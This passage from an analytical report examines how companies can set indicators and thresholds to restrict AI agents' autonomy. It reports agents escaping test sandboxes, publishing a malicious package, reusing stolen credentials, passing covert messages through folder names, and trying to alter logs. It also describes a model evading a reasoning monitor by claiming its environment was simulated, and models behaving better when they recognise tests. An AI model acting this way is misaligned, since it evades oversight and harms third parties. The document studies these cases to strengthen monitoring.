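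| Week | Violations that happened | Found that week | Four-week count at the time | Four-week count after late discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 10 | **16** |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 11 | **20** |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 12 | **24** |

With a threshold of 15, the count in the completed record crosses the threshold in week 6, but the count managers saw levels off at 12. Chance may still push it over, since a Poisson count with an average of 12 reaches 15 at about 23% of checks, compared with 98% for the full average of 24. There is a 46% chance that three separate windows in a row will all stay below the threshold, and the agents commit 48 extra violations in the 12 weeks those windows cover. Weekly checks in between would make it somewhat more likely that the count reaches the threshold in that time.

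The problem here arises because reviewers promptly find a smaller share of violations than before. If they had always found only half promptly, the company would have set its threshold based on that half, and the number found would have tripled when total violations tripled. So a company should worry most about changes that make agents both more dangerous and harder to review, such as longer tasks or a new model that writes more code.

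The written rule also has to specify whether a violation counts in the week it happened or the week someone found it. If the rule uses the week it happened, a violation found eight weeks later never enters the current four-week window. The record eventually shows a count of 24, but the trigger never fires. With the week of discovery, the late findings begin to arrive in week 13. The count then rises to 15 and the trigger fires, seven weeks later than it would have with prompt discovery.

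If violations are counted by date of discovery, a review of last year's logs could turn up ten old violations and reduce the autonomy of agents that are now behaving well. That seems the better mistake, because investigators can quickly establish that the violations are old and check whether someone has fixed the cause. The company should record both the date each violation occurred and the date it was discovered, and keep each Monday's count as it stood. Otherwise an auditor who sees the table after later discoveries have been added will think that managers ignored a count of 16 in week 6.

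Bank regulators face a related problem with the credit-to-GDP gap. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compared the gap that US officials could have calculated at the time with the gap calculated later, and found revisions as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend rather than from corrections to the credit and GDP figures, because at the end of a series the filter that estimates the trend cannot yet distinguish a lasting rise in credit from a temporary boom. This does not refute the evidence that the gap gives early warning of crises, since that evidence used a trend calculated only from earlier data. But people should test a rule on the numbers they would have had when they needed to act. A company that tested its rule on the completed table above would conclude that the rule fires in week 6, even though the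 data available that week would not have triggered it.

### Correcting for late reports

Epidemiologists and insurers routinely estimate how many recent cases or claims they have not heard about yet. The invented company could do the same if its reviewers' delays followed a stable pattern. Let $n_a$ be the number of violations found so far among those that happened $a$ weeks ago, and let $F_a$ be the share that reviewers have normally found by then. The estimated weekly rate is:

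$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n_0 + n_1 + n_2 + n_3}{F_0 + F_1 + F_2 + F_3}$$

Suppose reviewers normally find 50% of violations in the week they happen, 70% by the second week, 85% by the third and 95% by the fourth. These shares add up to 3. If the company has found 12 violations from the last four weeks, the estimated rate is 12/3, or 4 a week, so the corrected four-week count is 16. That is above the threshold of 15, although the raw count is below it.

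The correction fixes the average, but it can't supply the missing evidence. At the normal rate of 2 a week, the company would have found about 6 violations at any check, and the corrected count would reach 15 by chance about 2.0% of the time, slightly more often than the 1.7% for complete records. The chance of detecting a tripling two weeks after it happens depends much more on the method:

| Method | Chance of being over the threshold two weeks after the rate triples |
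|---|---|
| Raw count, with late discovery | 13% |
| Corrected count, with late discovery | 40% |
| Complete count, with immediate discovery | 63% |

The correction recovers about half of the loss and requires almost no extra resources, so a company with good records of its delays should use it. Its weakness is that $F_a$ is estimated from past data. In the earlier example, reviewers had always found everything within a week, so the correction would have left the count of 12 unchanged. The company would not learn that the share found within a week had fallen until the late discoveries arrived.

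The company would detect the fall sooner with seeded checks, which Weber and Taneja recommend for keeping reviewers attentive. If it plants 80 violations in the logs over four weeks and reviewers find 40, they are probably catching between 39% and 61% of violations. The 12 real violations they found then suggest a true count of between about 20 and 31, before allowing for chance variation in the 12. Even 20 is well above the threshold. But this only works if the planted violations are as hard to spot as the real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know about.

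This kind of correction would not have helped with Anthropic's January incident. Reviewers had found nothing, so dividing their count by any share would still have given zero.

### Reading the transcripts continuously

The more direct remedy is to find violations sooner. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

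The delay matters because some of the harm happened very quickly. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. A daily review would probably have come too late to prevent this, and a weekly count certainly would have.

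Blocking an action reduces the lag for that action to almost nothing, but it doesn't lower the agents' autonomy for the next task. The invented company could count blocked attempts each week and use the count as a slow indicator for reducing autonomy. This indicator would have hardly any discovery delay and would include attempts that did no harm. The company would need a new threshold for it, because better monitoring finds more violations.

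Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that normally watch for hacking by its Claude Fable 5 model would have stopped all three incidents. Another set, which normally blocks dangerous actions in products such as its coding agent, would have stopped two. New monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Claude had written that its environment was simulated and the monitors accepted this. That is a serious failure, since such monitors need to catch misbehaviour even when the model gives a plausible excuse.

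These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of incidents that Anthropic already knew about when it tested the monitors. They give little idea of how often the monitors would miss something new or stop harmless work. Both laboratories also had relevant safeguards before the summer but ran their hacking tests without them. OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Companies remove such safeguards from hacking tests to measure what a model can do, so independent monitoring matters most in those tests.

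Reviewing old transcripts is a much bigger job than monitoring new ones. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). At one minute each, one person would have needed roughly 77 working years to read those. Anthropic used Claude instead, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The search was thorough for violations that involved the internet, but the initial scan would have missed an agent that misused data inside the company.

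The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that, under laws requiring laboratories to report incidents, most obligations begin only when a company learns of a problem, so a company that searches less has less to report. A trigger for reducing autonomy has the same flaw, because the agents keep their autonomy for as long as nobody looks for problems. The invented company could remove this incentive to search less by adding a minimum amount of review to its rule. If reviewers had not examined, say, 95% of the previous week's high-risk tasks by Monday, the throttle would take effect regardless of the count.

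### Restricting agents while people investigate

A company can act before it has classified an incident. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its reviewers found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and confirmed the three incidents a day later. If the suspicion had been wrong, Anthropic would have lost about a day of testing. OpenAI chose to wait on 27 June, and concedes in its report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

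If a week's restriction costs the hypothetical company $10,000 and would prevent a $1 million breach, a 1% chance that an alert is the start of such a breach is enough to justify the restriction. By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped its run in June, when responders already knew that agents were probing the network and exchanging messages through a service meant for software packages. This is easier to judge in hindsight, and the on-call staff may have seen many strange but harmless test runs.

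Frequent alerts make the policy expensive. Suppose they arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ a week, and each one restricts the agents for $d$ weeks while someone investigates. The share of time under restriction is:

$$1 - e^{-rd}$$

If there is one alert a week and each investigation takes two days, the agents are restricted about 25% of the time. If each investigation takes a week, they are restricted 63% of the time. A company that wants provisional restrictions therefore needs people who can investigate quickly. It can also restrict only the agents or the tool involved in the alert, as Malik's system does for categories of network faults.

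Keeping the restriction until a named person has recorded what happened and why it is safe to continue is safer than letting it expire after a few days. With automatic expiry, the agents would regain their autonomy by default before a slow investigation had finished. The named person can still be wrong. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

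OpenAI's restart on 7 July is an example of a provisional restriction ending too early. The company had removed the credentials that agents shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and reported the flaw to its developer. But the people in charge did not understand why agents were leaving one another messages. Within a day, the agents had built a new message board out of folder names.

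## Events the indicator never shows

Some of the break-ins of 2026 took months to discover, but a trigger can also miss an event permanently. An indicator might fail to respond to a dangerous event for any of four main reasons, and waiting for more data helps with only one of them.

| Why the count barely moves | Example at the invented company | Would more weeks of data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The event is too rare | Agents leak the customer database once in 100,000 tasks | Yes, but it takes more than half a year |
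| Nobody detects it | An agent hides a leak in ordinary network traffic | No |
| It fits no category | An agent pressures an employee into approving a merge, but only permission violations count | No |
| The evidence is spread across organisations | Customers report fraud to their banks, while the company's logs show a normal task | No |

### Too rare to count

Suppose each task has the same small, independent chance $p$ of leaking the database. The chance that $n$ tasks in a row cause no leak is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, one looks for the $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

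$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no event occurs in $n$ tasks, one can be 95% confident that the event rate $p$ is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

To support a claim that agents leak the database less than once in 100,000 tasks, the company therefore needs 300,000 clean tasks, or 30 weeks of work. A single leak in that time raises the requirement to about 474,000 tasks, or 47 weeks. Even agents that meet the standard will often leak during the first 300,000 tasks. If their true rate is half the limit, they have a 22% chance of finishing without a leak.

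Even a rate of one leak per 100,000 tasks means about five leaks a year at 10,000 tasks a week. The company would have to go three years without a leak to show that it averages less than one a year.

A four-week window contains far too little evidence to detect a change in such a rate:

| Leaks in four weeks | At 1 in 100,000 | At three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% |
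| 2 | 5% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 0.8% | 12% |

If the managers accept a false alarm at no more than 2% of checks, as they did for ordinary violations, they have to set the threshold at 3 leaks. If the leak rate then tripled, the trigger would have a 12% chance of firing at any one check. Leaks of the whole database are rare and very damaging, so the company should restrict the agents after the first one, as *Safe-SDL* does for laboratory incidents, rather than wait for a third.

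The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every leak. If they notice only a share $d$ of leaks, the limit becomes $3/(dn)$. If $d$ is one half, the company needs 600,000 clean tasks, and if $d$ is zero, no number is enough.

### Reviewers who stop looking and models that recognise tests

The human correction rate is the share of outputs with errors multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes errors in 4% of its outputs throughout the year, and reviewers catch three quarters of them at first, then half, then a quarter. The measured correction rate falls from 3% to 2% to 1%, and the agent appears to be improving steadily.

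Errors that reviewers miss are a serious problem for rules that reward improvement. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule requires a falling correction rate, which increasingly careless reviewers will also produce. A person still has to authorise the promotion, but is probably looking at the same falling rate. Weber and Taneja want companies to monitor how engaged reviewers are, though they have no data on how quickly attention declines.

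In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist describes testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The writer often didn't understand the commands it asked permission to run, and got annoyed with approving them one after another, so the writer gave blanket permission for many common ones. That would have improved the agent's intervention rate without any change in the agent, though this is only one person's experience.

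Test scores can improve for a similar reason. Researchers and AI laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026 that some advanced models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they think they are being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tempting tasks when it takes them to be real, and in 0.2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured violation rate is:

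$$0.8 \times 0.2\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 0.56\%$$

The measured rate is little more than a quarter of the rate in real work. If a new version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.29%. The company would see violations fall by nearly half, even though the rate in real work had not changed.

The company can't fix this by multiplying its test results by a constant, because tests can also overstate the risk. A model that is more reckless when it believes it is in a simulation will look worse in tests it recognises than it is in ordinary work. In Anthropic's break-ins, Claude attacked real systems while apparently believing they were simulated.

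Agents may also tamper with the records an indicator relies on. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, says agents later obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool at the laboratory. A clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened if agents can edit it, so a company should keep the records behind its indicator on a system its agents cannot reach.

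### A stress test of escalation rules

People can see a dangerous event clearly and still not count it because it fits no category. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps in rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Like any trigger, these rules depend on definitions, data and a threshold, although they don't restrict agents.

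The researchers built a framework of eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on incident rules from fields such as public health and finance. They then used it to work through ten incidents step by step, as in a tabletop exercise. For each, they asked whether the framework would have escalated the incident, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data were available, to see when the answer would change.

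The framework classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It dealt well with sudden, severe incidents, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. It discarded a case in which OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, the company allegedly failed to warn the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion because the AI had not caused the shooting, even though there may have been a serious failure of the company's safeguards.

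Harm that built up from many small cases was harder to classify. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the framework's five-point severity scale, below the 4 needed for escalation. The framework therefore groups incidents with a common cause and judges them together. Even as a group, the images did not reach 4 in any single category of harm, because the scale did not adequately describe lost dignity or psychological distress. Gomez and colleagues still list the case as "escalate", so the result seems to have depended more on their judgement of the total harm than on the scale.

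They found similar gaps in the law. On their reading, California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to contain the model. The law also has no provision for combining related incidents, whereas EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause.

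The invented company also needs such a provision. Its agents could unnecessarily open one customer record in each of 40,000 tasks. If reviewers class each case as minor, the count of serious violations will stay at 8 even though the agents have collected 40,000 records.

For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues recommend something close to a slow indicator. OpenAI has estimated, for example, that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule triggered by the existence of such harm would be triggered permanently, so the paper proposes responding to an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. Slow indicators are well suited to this, but developers would first have to agree on what to count and then publish the figures continuously. At present they publish only snapshots.

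The stress test can reveal ways that rules fail but not how often they fail, because the same researchers designed the framework, chose the ten incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

### Two indicators that stayed healthy

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the pressurised coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had introduced colour-coded safety ratings in April 2000, and Davis-Besse had received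 only green, the best rating.

One of the NRC's indicators tracked coolant leakage from unidentified sources. It stayed green up to 0.5 gallons a minute, half the legal limit. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* confirms that leakage at Davis-Besse never exceeded that level while the indicator was in use. Before then, leakage had reached 0.8 gallons a minute, mainly because of a separate problem with a relief valve. GAO found that after the plant fixed the valve, leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, compared with a historical level of about 0.06.

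A threshold of double the normal level, like the one the invented company first chose, would have caught this. It would not catch every such case, because according to the NRC report, leaks too small for the usual instruments to measure directly can corrode steel by about four inches a year. But there was plenty of other evidence. Workers had to clean acid deposits off the plant's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and rust particles collected in the filters of its radiation monitors. None of the indicators included these signs, and the inspectors who knew about them did not realise what they meant together.

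GAO also found that the plant's reputation as a good performer led to fewer inspections. AI agents with good records could likewise get less review, which would make the company less likely to discover that the records were wrong.

Credit Suisse had issued contingent capital, and under Swiss law investors in that capital could lose their whole investment if the bank got into trouble. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes two triggers, one numerical and one left to the regulator's discretion. The numerical trigger applied if the bank's highest-quality capital fell to 7% of its risk-weighted assets. In mid-March 2023, the bank was close to insolvency, but its capital ratio was about 14%, according to central bank findings reported in finews.asia's *AT1 Drama*.

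*Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, confirms that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. But after years of scandals, clients had lost confidence and were withdrawing their money very fast. The capital ratio measured the bank's ability to absorb losses, which was not the immediate problem. This is an awkward case for triggers based on fundamentals, because the danger showed up in the withdrawals rather than the capital ratio.

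FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write the bonds down to zero anyway, citing a clause in their contracts that covered extraordinary government support, which the bank had just received (FINMA, 2023). A Swiss court later annulled the order, holding that no contractual trigger had occurred and that the bank still had adequate capital (Mondaq, *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court Has Annulled FINMA's Decision on Credit Suisse*). Oxford Law Blogs criticises the ruling as too formalistic and likely to make supervisors even slower to act.

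finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* attributes part of the difficulty to the wording of the contracts, which the regulator had to approve before the bank issued the bonds. Similarly, an AI company that wants the power to restrict agents while the indicator looks healthy should write that power into the rule from the start and name the person who can use it. Otherwise, anyone who opposes the restriction can cite the healthy reading against it.

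### When no organisation has the whole picture

One case in the stress test was a group of influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They used AI to mass-produce fake news articles and published them through a network that impersonated real news outlets. The case rated "escalate" under Gomez and colleagues' framework, but only because intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and independent media auditors had already uncovered it with evidence from outside AI developers' systems. Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers could not have detected the pattern even by pooling all their data. Someone who asks a chatbot for a news article looks much like any other user, and the deception happens after the text has left the developer's system.

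In another case, an AI coding agent researched a volunteer software maintainer and publicly attacked him because he had rejected its code. This kind of behaviour should reduce an agent's autonomy, but no company could add the incident to its count because nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it used.

Developers can often see a dangerous act but not the harm that follows, and the outsiders who see the harm don't know what caused it. Gomez and colleagues add that developers have the least incentive to report what they see, and they regard this as an argument for mandatory reporting.

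### Planted incidents, near misses and outside reports

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A company can test its own reviewers by planting incidents, such as 30 fake database leaks, in its logs without warning them. If the reviewers find all 30, they probably miss fewer than about 10% of such leaks, by the rule of three. The exercise can also test whether staff classify the leaks as serious and whether engineers then withdraw the right permissions.

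Planted incidents measure how well the company would detect a leak, but they don't show how often leaks happen or reveal harm outside its systems. They also don't cover kinds of leak that nobody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, much as models recognise tests.

Near misses, like other lesser breaches, are more common than disasters. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran them. A count of near misses would include this incident, which a count of completed email thefts would leave out.

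Suppose the invented company records 50 near misses for every leak. At one leak in 100,000 tasks, it would have about 20 near misses in four weeks, and a tripling to 60 would be unmistakable. This assumes the ratio stays at 50. If a monitor that blocks leaks becomes less effective, some near misses turn into leaks, and the near-miss count falls as the danger rises. A better monitor raises the count while reducing leaks. The company therefore needs to know how well the monitor works before it can interpret the count, and planted incidents can help measure this. Near misses still give no warning of an attack that succeeds on the first attempt.

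Someone also has to report near misses. Aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting. A company that reduces its agents' autonomy whenever the number of reported near misses rises may discourage reports, because the teams that use the agents will lose time if they report. It could partly avoid this problem by having an automatic monitor count near misses.

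Reports from outside the company can reveal harm that its records don't show. Hugging Face announced an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But victims often don't notice an intrusion or can't tell whose agent was involved, and readers of a fake news article have no reason to complain to an AI developer. Outside investigators can look further, but only as far as the company allows. The New Indian Express reports that the team reviewing OpenAI's incident had six days on site and no access to the model.

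The rule should also let a single credible outside report of severe harm restrict the agents immediately. If a customer proves that an agent stole the database and the company only adds one violation to its total, the agents keep their permissions.

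## When capabilities jump between measurements

An agent's abilities can keep growing after an indicator crosses its threshold and before the company withdraws permissions. The threshold therefore has to be below the level the company considers dangerous. How far below depends on how fast and how evenly the indicator rises.

### Steady growth

Suppose the indicator is a capability score that doubles every $d$ months, and that $L$ months pass between the score crossing the threshold $T$ and the agents losing autonomy. By then the score has reached $T \times 2^{L/d}$. To keep that at or below a dangerous level $D$, the company needs:

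$$T \le \frac{D}{2^{L/d}}$$

If the score doubles every four months and the lag is three months, the score grows by a factor of $2^{3/4} \approx 1.68$ during the lag, so the threshold must be at or below 59% of the dangerous level. The table gives the highest safe threshold, as a share of the dangerous level, for other doubling times and lags.

| Doubling time | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months |
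|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| 4 months | 84% | 59% | 35% |
| 3 months | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 months | 71% | 35% | 12.5% |

A capability score can realistically lag by three months, because a company that tests every quarter may run a test just before the capability crosses the threshold. The test itself also takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts one of its evaluations at one to two weeks or more.

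The doubling time is harder to estimate. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. With a three-month lag, the threshold could be as high as 72% of the dangerous level if the horizon doubles every 196 days, but only 49% if it doubles every 89 days.

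This margin makes the company act $L$ months early, so if the lag turns out to be zero, the company loses only $L$ months of full autonomy. Safeguards that nobody has built yet need a much larger margin. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, write that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. At a four-month doubling time, the score grows 64-fold in two years, so a trigger to start that work would have to fire at 1.6% of the dangerous level.

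### Steps between models

Agents run on one model until the company adopts another, and then the capability score moves all at once. Let $J$ be the largest factor by which the next model could outscore the last. A model just below the threshold leaves the agents free, and its successor could score $J \times T$. If the successor inherits the same permissions until its first test, the company needs:

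$$T \le \frac{D}{J}$$

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 and four successive models score 20, 30, 45 and 180. The company does not know these scores in advance and has to guess $J$.

| Assumed $J$ | Threshold | Model scoring 20 | Model scoring 30 | Model scoring 45 | Model scoring 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Free | Free | Free | Free and dangerous until the throttle takes effect |
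| 4 | 25 | Free | Throttled | Throttled | Throttled |
| 10 | 10 | Throttled | Throttled | Throttled | Throttled |

With a guess of 2, the rule takes effect too late for the one model that matters. With a guess of 10, the restrictions always apply, so the indicator serves no purpose. A guess of 4 works, but only someone who already knew about the last jump could have picked it, and the rule still restricts the agents for two harmless models.

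A model with score $s$ can keep its autonomy only if $J$ is smaller than $D/s$. For the model scoring 45, $D/s$ is 2.2, so a company that thinks the next model might be 2.5 times as capable has to restrict the current model's autonomy now, even though it is less than halfway to the dangerous level.

Testing more often can make the steps between measurements smaller. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests whenever training compute has grown by a set proportion. If a fourfold jump were spread evenly over four such tests, each step would be a factor of 1.41, and the threshold could rise to 71% of the dangerous level. A company that buys its models from someone else can't do this, because it first sees the model after training ends.

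### Scores from 2025 and 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. Its January table gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. A March analysis by METR (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, 2.2 times as long. Steady doubling every four months would have produced a factor of 1.4 over those two months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only the second includes METR's 3 March correction of a modelling mistake, which lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the factor would be 2.8.

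The result surprised people who follow these numbers closely. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The earlier trend had implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

But nobody knows precisely how large this jump is. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Compared with 320 minutes, the jump could be anything from zero to twelvefold. A company that used the upper end for $J$ would set its threshold at 8% of the dangerous level.

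When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. If a company considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous and sets its threshold at 59% of that, the threshold is about 24 hours, which is beyond what the test can reliably measure. The rule should therefore state that a score at the test's ceiling counts as crossing the threshold.

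Scores jumped much more on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.5% for the best model at the March release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, both on the standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect models to the test for like-for-like comparisons.

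| Measure | Change | $J$ | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 320 to 719 minutes | 2.2 | 45% of the dangerous level |
| ARC-AGI-3, March to July | 0.5% to 30.2% | 60 | 1.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, July to September | 30.2% to 62.7% | 2.1 | 48% |

The factor of 60 is due in large part to the low starting score, since any real progress from 0.5% produces a large ratio. A percentage score also stops at 100, so no later jump on this test can exceed a factor of 1.6. A company that used one value of $J$ for the whole series would be badly wrong for some part of it.

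None of these scores measures danger directly. METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything related to harm. A longer time horizon suggests that an agent could do more damage, but the risk also depends on the agent's permissions, safeguards and behavior.

Letting agents work unsupervised for as long as their time horizon would also be a mistake. METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon describes how difficult tasks are for people, not how long an AI can work independently. Agents often finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for unsupervised work. METR's model predicts that Opus 4.6 reaches 80% success at a task length of only about 70 minutes.

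### Whether the jumps are real

Some jumps come from changes to the test. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. A company with a threshold of 180 minutes would have restricted its GPT-5 agents because METR had revised its tasks. Such a company should run its existing model on any new version of a test and recalculate the threshold before comparing scores.

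The harness can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another that included tools OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The first score is better for comparing models, but a company whose agents have similar tools would learn more about its agents' capabilities from the second.

METR's statistical model adds a stranger problem. It estimates the chance that a model completes a task of human length $t$ as:

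$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and can cross 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by recalculating the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, although the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. A rule that reduces autonomy above a 10-hour horizon would therefore have restricted the real model but not the better one.

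A handful of tasks also had a large effect. Without METR's public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the increase from Opus 4.5 less than a factor of 2. Most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. The difference comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, Opus 4.6 really was much better at one kind of work, and the overall figure exaggerated how widely the improvement applied.

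Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost evenly, so the finding casts more doubt on the rapid gains of earlier models than on the step from 5 hours to 12.

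The best evidence against sudden jumps comes from combining many tests, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167, an only slightly faster rate of about 16 points a year. If the index is a fair guide, capability has been growing quickly and smoothly, and the margins in the first table are the relevant ones.

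An average across many tests will look smoother than any one of them, so it can hide a jump in a capability the company cares about. A model could suddenly become much better at breaking into computers while its overall score rose by the usual amount.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

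The newer scores from internal models continue the steeper line, which is hard to reconcile with a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record could be described that way if only public models were counted.

The finding still has several weak points. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. One explanation for the 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't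 settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Others doubt that any such benchmark reflects ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. The length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published enough detail.

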